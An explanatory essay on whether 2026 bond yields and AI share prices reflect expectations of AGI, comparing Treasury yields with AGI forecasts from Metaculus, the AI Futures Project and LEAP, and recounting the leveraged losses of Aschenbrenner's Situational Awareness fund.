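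The study is good evidence that bond investors treat AI as important for the whole economy, but it reveals little about what they expect AI to do. Its weakest point is the small sample. The windows around releases overlap heavily in 2025, and leaving out certain sets of two or three dates makes the result statistically insignificant. Nvidia's shares also showed no lasting reaction to the same releases, which is odd because news about AI should matter more to a chipmaker than to the US Treasury.

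### Where yields stand in late 2026

The study's sample ends before this year's large rise in yields. The 30-year yield reached its low for the year in February, and by the end of September it had passed 5.61%, a level last reached in 2002, according to The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026). It peaked in early October and had fallen to 5.23% by 25 November. The 10-year yield was 4.85% in late November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.85% as Buyers Chase Duration* (2026).

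These figures include compensation for expected inflation. The best guide to the real rate is the 30-year inflation-protected bond, which the Treasury sold on 20 August at a yield of 2.973%, according to 东方财富网's *美国财政部拍卖80亿美元30年期通胀保值国债（TIPS） 得标利率2.973% 投标倍数2.82* (2026), a Chinese auction report. Ordinary 30-year yields have returned to roughly their late-August level, so the real yield is probably still near 3%.

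That is almost exactly what the formula gives for 2% growth and no transformative AI. But the match depends on the assumed impatience and aversion, which nobody can measure precisely. Real rates were far lower in the 2010s, although the formula would have given about 3% then too. If the normal long-term real rate is 1%, the remaining two percentage points would have to come from AI, which in the 30-year example would require a 45% chance of the jump. The same yield therefore fits a probability of zero or of nearly one half, depending on which rate we take as normal.

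### Whether bonds are pricing AI

In spring 2026 the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan argued that long-term bond markets "may finally be repricing" for AI. He reasoned that AI raises the demand for money to invest, which Goldman Sachs puts at $7.6tn over five years, and should later raise productivity. Both would lift the neutral interest rate, the real rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the original argument with two other economists, was more sceptical in a podcast interview on 31 March, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates. Yields have risen since then, so part of the disagreement may be due to timing.

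Inflation explains some of the rise. Dolan himself blames part of it on the oil shock from the Iran war, and buyers of ordinary bonds demand higher yields when they expect prices to rise. But *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that inflation-adjusted yields also rose, and by August were at their highest in more than a decade across major economies. Oil can still affect real yields if investors expect central banks to respond with high interest rates, though that effect should be smaller on a 30-year bond than on a two-year one.

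Government borrowing is a stronger rival to Dolan's explanation. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?* (Brooks, 2026), the economist Robin Brooks compares how much each part of the American economy saves and invests. The government's deficit is large by historical standards, while companies are much less short of savings than they were during the dot-com boom. He concludes that investors want a higher premium for holding government debt because the government borrows too much.

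Brooks found further support in early November, when AI shares fell sharply on fears of stricter rules for data centres. If AI had been pushing yields up, yields should have dropped too, but *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) reports essentially no effect. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that the 30-year yield did fall during an earlier AI scare on 15 October, by 0.10 percentage points, even though two inflation reports came in higher than expected. Neither episode proves much, because the 30-year yield often moves that far without any news about AI.

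Supporters of the AI explanation disagree about how AI raises yields. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* says technology companies are borrowing so much that the government has to compete with them for lenders. That competition would raise yields even if lenders thought the data centres were a waste of money. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks investors may instead expect a productivity boom. *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually* (Klein, 2026) also attributes the rise to confidence in growth, pointing out that American incomes and spending are rising by about 7% a year before inflation, which makes a yield of 5% look low.

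The Dutch bank ING attributes about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through growth expectations, and regards inflation and deficits as the main causes, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). The 30-year yield rose by about one percentage point from February to October, so AI's share would be about 0.2 points. In the 30-year example, that could come from a 6% chance of growth jumping to 30%. It could equally come from everyone expecting the economy to grow 0.2 points faster each year, which a good but ordinary technology could achieve.

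Dolan is probably right that AI has some effect on bonds, but the evidence for a large effect is weak, and his argument doesn't depend on AI being transformative. He also says the effect might fade if AI reduces workers' share of income, because they would spend less and interest rates could fall again.

The gap between 10-year and 30-year yields gives a rough check on how likely investors could think transformative AI is. A 20% chance of the jump after year 10 would add 0.74 percentage points to the 30-year yield and nothing to the 10-year yield. In late November the gap was about 0.38 points. If belief in the jump explained the whole gap, the implied chance would be about 11%, but the term premium normally explains some of the gap, which makes the implied chance lower. The chance could still be higher if investors expect the jump within ten years, which would raise both yields, or if pension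 funds' demand for very long bonds is holding the 30-year yield down.

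## Why market prices and AGI forecasts differ

Today's bond prices fit anything from no chance of an AI growth explosion to nearly even odds, depending on what counts as a normal interest rate. AGI forecasts also range from next year to the middle of the century. Some of the apparent conflict between prices and forecasts comes from comparing different events, because a forecast is about when a technical capability will arrive, while a price depends on growth and profits.

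### The latest AGI timelines

Metaculus combines the predictions of about 1,900 people on its question about general AI. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, forecasts how quickly AI will take over AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave the group's newest estimates on 10 November. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and trained forecasters. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article, reports the panel's spring survey. The latest large survey of AI researchers dates from 2023, and *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports its results.

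| Forecast | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, second half of 2026 | One system that passes a hard Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, averages 90% on an exam of academic subjects and solves 90% of a set of coding problems at the first attempt | Median November 2030, with the middle half of the distribution between March 2028 and October 2036 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |
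| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outperform people at every task | 10% chance by 2027, median 2047 |
| LEAP, April to May 2026 | AI that outperforms top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost | Median 2050 |

The Metaculus criteria, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, include exams and the assembly of a model car. Current models do very well on such exams, so the assembly task probably explains much of the remaining wait. An easier Metaculus question, about a "weakly general" system, has a median forecast of September 2027.

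Most of these dates have moved closer. The main Metaculus question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of June 2033 in late October 2025. The median had barely changed by February 2026, then moved more than two years earlier.

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, although their median forecasts were later. By the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" was late 2029, and the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought it forward to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all the group's forecasters expect one in 2027.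 The main reason was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is doing more of the work.

The last comparable survey of researchers was in 2023. Sarma and colleagues note that the median forecast had moved 13 years earlier in the year before that survey.

Forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. In the same survey, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task was 2047, but for every occupation it was 2116. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, and Lee objects that this will make the prediction hard to score.

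But definitions can't explain why LEAP's forecast is so much later than the AI Futures Project's, because LEAP's definition of AGI is less demanding. The LEAP panel answered before this autumn's evidence of faster progress, which may account for part of the gap. Sarma and his colleagues also find that people in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. So investors who don't expect AGI soon disagree with some forecasters and agree with others.

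### From AGI to growth and profits

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why AGI could speed up growth. He describes today's economy as

Y = A × F(K, L)

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital such as factories, and *L* is labour. Companies can build more factories but not more workers, so labour limits growth. With AGI, *L* becomes *L + M*, where *M* is machines that can do any human job. Companies can keep adding machines, so labour no longer limits growth.

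The argument depends on robots as well as software. Korinek assumes that robots follow soon after AGI, but says that those able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years. Until they exist, physical work would still limit growth. Suppose office work takes up half of all working hours and AI makes it free. If all the office workers moved into physical jobs, output would roughly double. If that doubling took ten years, output would grow by about 7% a year, and the boost would then end.

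Metaculus forecasters expect something similar. Their median for world economic growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, with the middle half of the distribution between 3.4% and 11.6%. They also expect America's employment rate to fall to about 40%, from about 60% now. Only 35 people answered the growth question and 28 the employment one, so these forecasts are much weaker than the one for AGI's arrival date.

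Today's shareholders may not keep the gains from AGI, so their profits need a separate probability. The table below multiplies the probabilities of each step for two of the forecasts. The AGI probabilities come from the forecasters (50% is the middle of the AI Futures Project's range), and the others are only illustrations.

| Step | Metaculus | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 75% by October 2036 | 50% before 2028 |
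| Nobody deliberately slows AI down | already included | 80% |
| Growth then jumps to 30% a year | 10% | 60% |
| **Chance that matters for a government bond** | **7.5%** | **24%** |
| Today's shareholders keep much of the gain | 40% | 40% |
| **Chance that matters for a share** | **3%** | **about 10%** |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts need the second step because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AGI they describe implies a higher chance of a growth jump because it is far more capable than a system that passes the Metaculus tests.

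In the earlier 30-year bond example, growth jumped after year 10, almost exactly when the Metaculus column ends. A 7.5% chance of that jump adds only about 0.26 percentage points to the yield. Investors could accept the Metaculus date for AGI and still buy 30-year bonds at today's prices.

That conclusion leaves out milder growth. If AGI raised growth to 7.4% for the last twenty years of the bond's life, a 75% chance of AGI would lift the real yield in the example from 3% to about 5.3%, while the actual real yield is near 3%. But if the normal rate without AI is 1%, the same forecast gives about 3.3%, which is close to the actual yield. The conflict between Metaculus and the bond market may therefore be small.

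The AI Futures Project's forecast is much harder to reconcile with bond prices. A 24% chance that growth jumps two years from now would raise a ten-year real yield from 3% to about 5.4%. The ordinary ten-year yield, which includes compensation for inflation, was only 4.85% in late November. If the usual interest rate formula is roughly right, bond investors do not believe this forecast.

Share prices alone can't show how likely investors think AGI is. If AGI would raise a company's value from $1tn to $10tn, a 3% chance of it adds 27% to the company's value today, and a 10% chance adds 90%. AI shares are expensive enough that some investors may already be paying for either chance.

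### Whether investors or forecasters know more

One argument for trusting markets is that investors lose money when they get AI wrong, while people on forecasting websites lose little more than reputation. Prices also combine what chip buyers, lenders, customers and AI company employees know, and much of that information never reaches a public forecast.

Anyone who knows better than the market can profit from that knowledge. Someone who expects AGI soon could borrow a 30-year bond and sell it, planning to buy it back at a lower price when yields rise. If the real yield on the bond in the example goes from 3% to 4%, its price falls by 26%. If enough people made this trade, they would push yields up until it was no longer profitable.

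Well-informed investors can correct market prices only if they control enough money. Few investors follow AI research closely, and the US government bond market is worth roughly $30tn, so a handful of specialists can't move it far. General forecasting skill also doesn't replace knowledge of the field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and the people who were slightly too optimistic were mostly heads of AI companies. Most bond investors are generalists too, and they may well have made the same mistake as the superforecasters.

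Market supporters can answer that AI itself will soon supply the missing expertise. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder whose company said its AI was beating the stock market by 25%, though he allows that this could be luck. If such systems work, they will make prices better informed, but their profits would also show that earlier prices were wrong.

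A bet on distant interest rates is risky even for someone who turns out to be right. If the yield in the example first falls from 3% to 2%, the bond's price rises by 35%, and a trader who has sold it short may run out of money before AGI arrives. But the trader can also profit before then, as soon as enough other investors change their minds, which could happen within months.

Forecasters also point out that money may matter less after AGI. Someone who expects extinction or unlimited plenty has little reason to collect winnings afterwards. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AI 2027*, a commenter who offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines accepts this, but calls certainty about doom or utopia a "super extreme view". He seems right that few people hold it. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of human extinction within five years of AGI at only 1%, and people who expect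 7% growth still have many uses for money. The objection explains why a few committed believers don't trade, but not why the whole bond market behaves as it does.

AGI forecasts have weaknesses too. Nobody can check them until the date has passed, so forecasters have almost no track record on the main question. Their models can also be fragile. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's 33-parameter model and notes that changing one parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August the AI Futures Project partly answered this by estimating the date in three ways, using coding speed, revenue and the length of tasks AI can complete. All three gave similar results.

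Three months later the group's forecasts moved sharply anyway. Under even its most aggressive model, there had been less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as METR's November estimate implies. That forecast was far too low, and Todd found that most other forecasters also erred on the side of caution.

People who study AI full time are therefore probably a better guide than bond yields to what AI will be able to do in the next year or two. They have no similar advantage in predicting economic growth, and the growth forecasts on Metaculus come from very few people. Bond yields are more useful for predicting growth, although we can't tell from them whether investors doubt the technology or only its economic effects.

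### A fund that bets on short timelines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has invested other people's money on the expectation that AGI will arrive soon. In a 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AGI by 2027 was plausible. He then started a hedge fund with the same name to invest in companies that would gain from AI. The fund made concentrated bets on AI shares, many with borrowed money, and its largest private investment was Anthropic.

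Borrowing nearly destroyed the hedge fund Situational Awareness in July 2026. Suppose a fund has $100 of its clients' money and borrows $200 to buy $300 of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, the fund loses $75 and has only $25 left after subtracting its debt. The bank then makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and the fund has to sell shares while prices are low. When AI shares dropped suddenly in July, Situational Awareness faced margin calls and sold a large part of its public shares to Citadel, a much bigger investment firm. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reported the sale at the end of the month. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the fund made a new $400m bet within about a week.

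The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. It must therefore have more than quintupled in the first half. An investment of $100 on 1 January would have grown to about $539 by the end of June, then fallen to $188.50 by the end of September. The same amount invested at the end of June would have fallen to $35. These figures exclude October's fall in AI shares.

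Aschenbrenner has since become more careful. In a letter to investors, he summed up the new policy as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never" (quoted in BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%*, 2026). After Anthropic's listing, about 70% of the portfolio was in public shares and 30% in private companies. He may reduce the Anthropic stake, although he still thought the shares were attractive at their listing price.

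The fund's results don't show whether AGI will arrive in 2027. An investor who had never thought about AGI could have profited from Anthropic's revenue growth, and the July loss came from too much borrowing, not from news that AI had stalled. This is also only one fund, famous because its results were so extreme. Others may have made the same bet and failed unnoticed.

The July sale does support one of the forecasters' arguments. A trader can be right about where prices will eventually go and still have to sell before they get there. If lenders force the investors with the strongest views on AI to sell, those views will have less influence on prices.

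### Where financial history helps

Wigglesworth's approach works well for explaining what happened to the fund in July. Like the European holders of American railway bonds in 1873, Aschenbrenner sold because he needed cash. Past booms are a good guide to how borrowing turns a fall in prices into forced selling, and to who bears the losses, often people who buy late or lend to the weakest companies.

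History is much less informative about when a new capability will arrive. People buying railway bonds in 1872 knew that trains worked, but not whether enough passengers and freight would pay for all the track. AI investors face the same doubt about demand for today's models, but AGI adds a technical question that bond investors have never had to answer. The share of past manias that ended badly is no evidence about whether AI will take over AI research next year.

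The date AGI arrives still matters for Wigglesworth's worry about debt. About half of Anthropic's computing commitments fall due before the end of 2030, which is close to the Metaculus median forecast for AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028 and AI companies can charge a lot for it, those bills may be easy to pay. If it arrives around 2050, as the LEAP panel expects, AI borrowers will have to rely on sales of more ordinary products to repay or refinance most of their debts.
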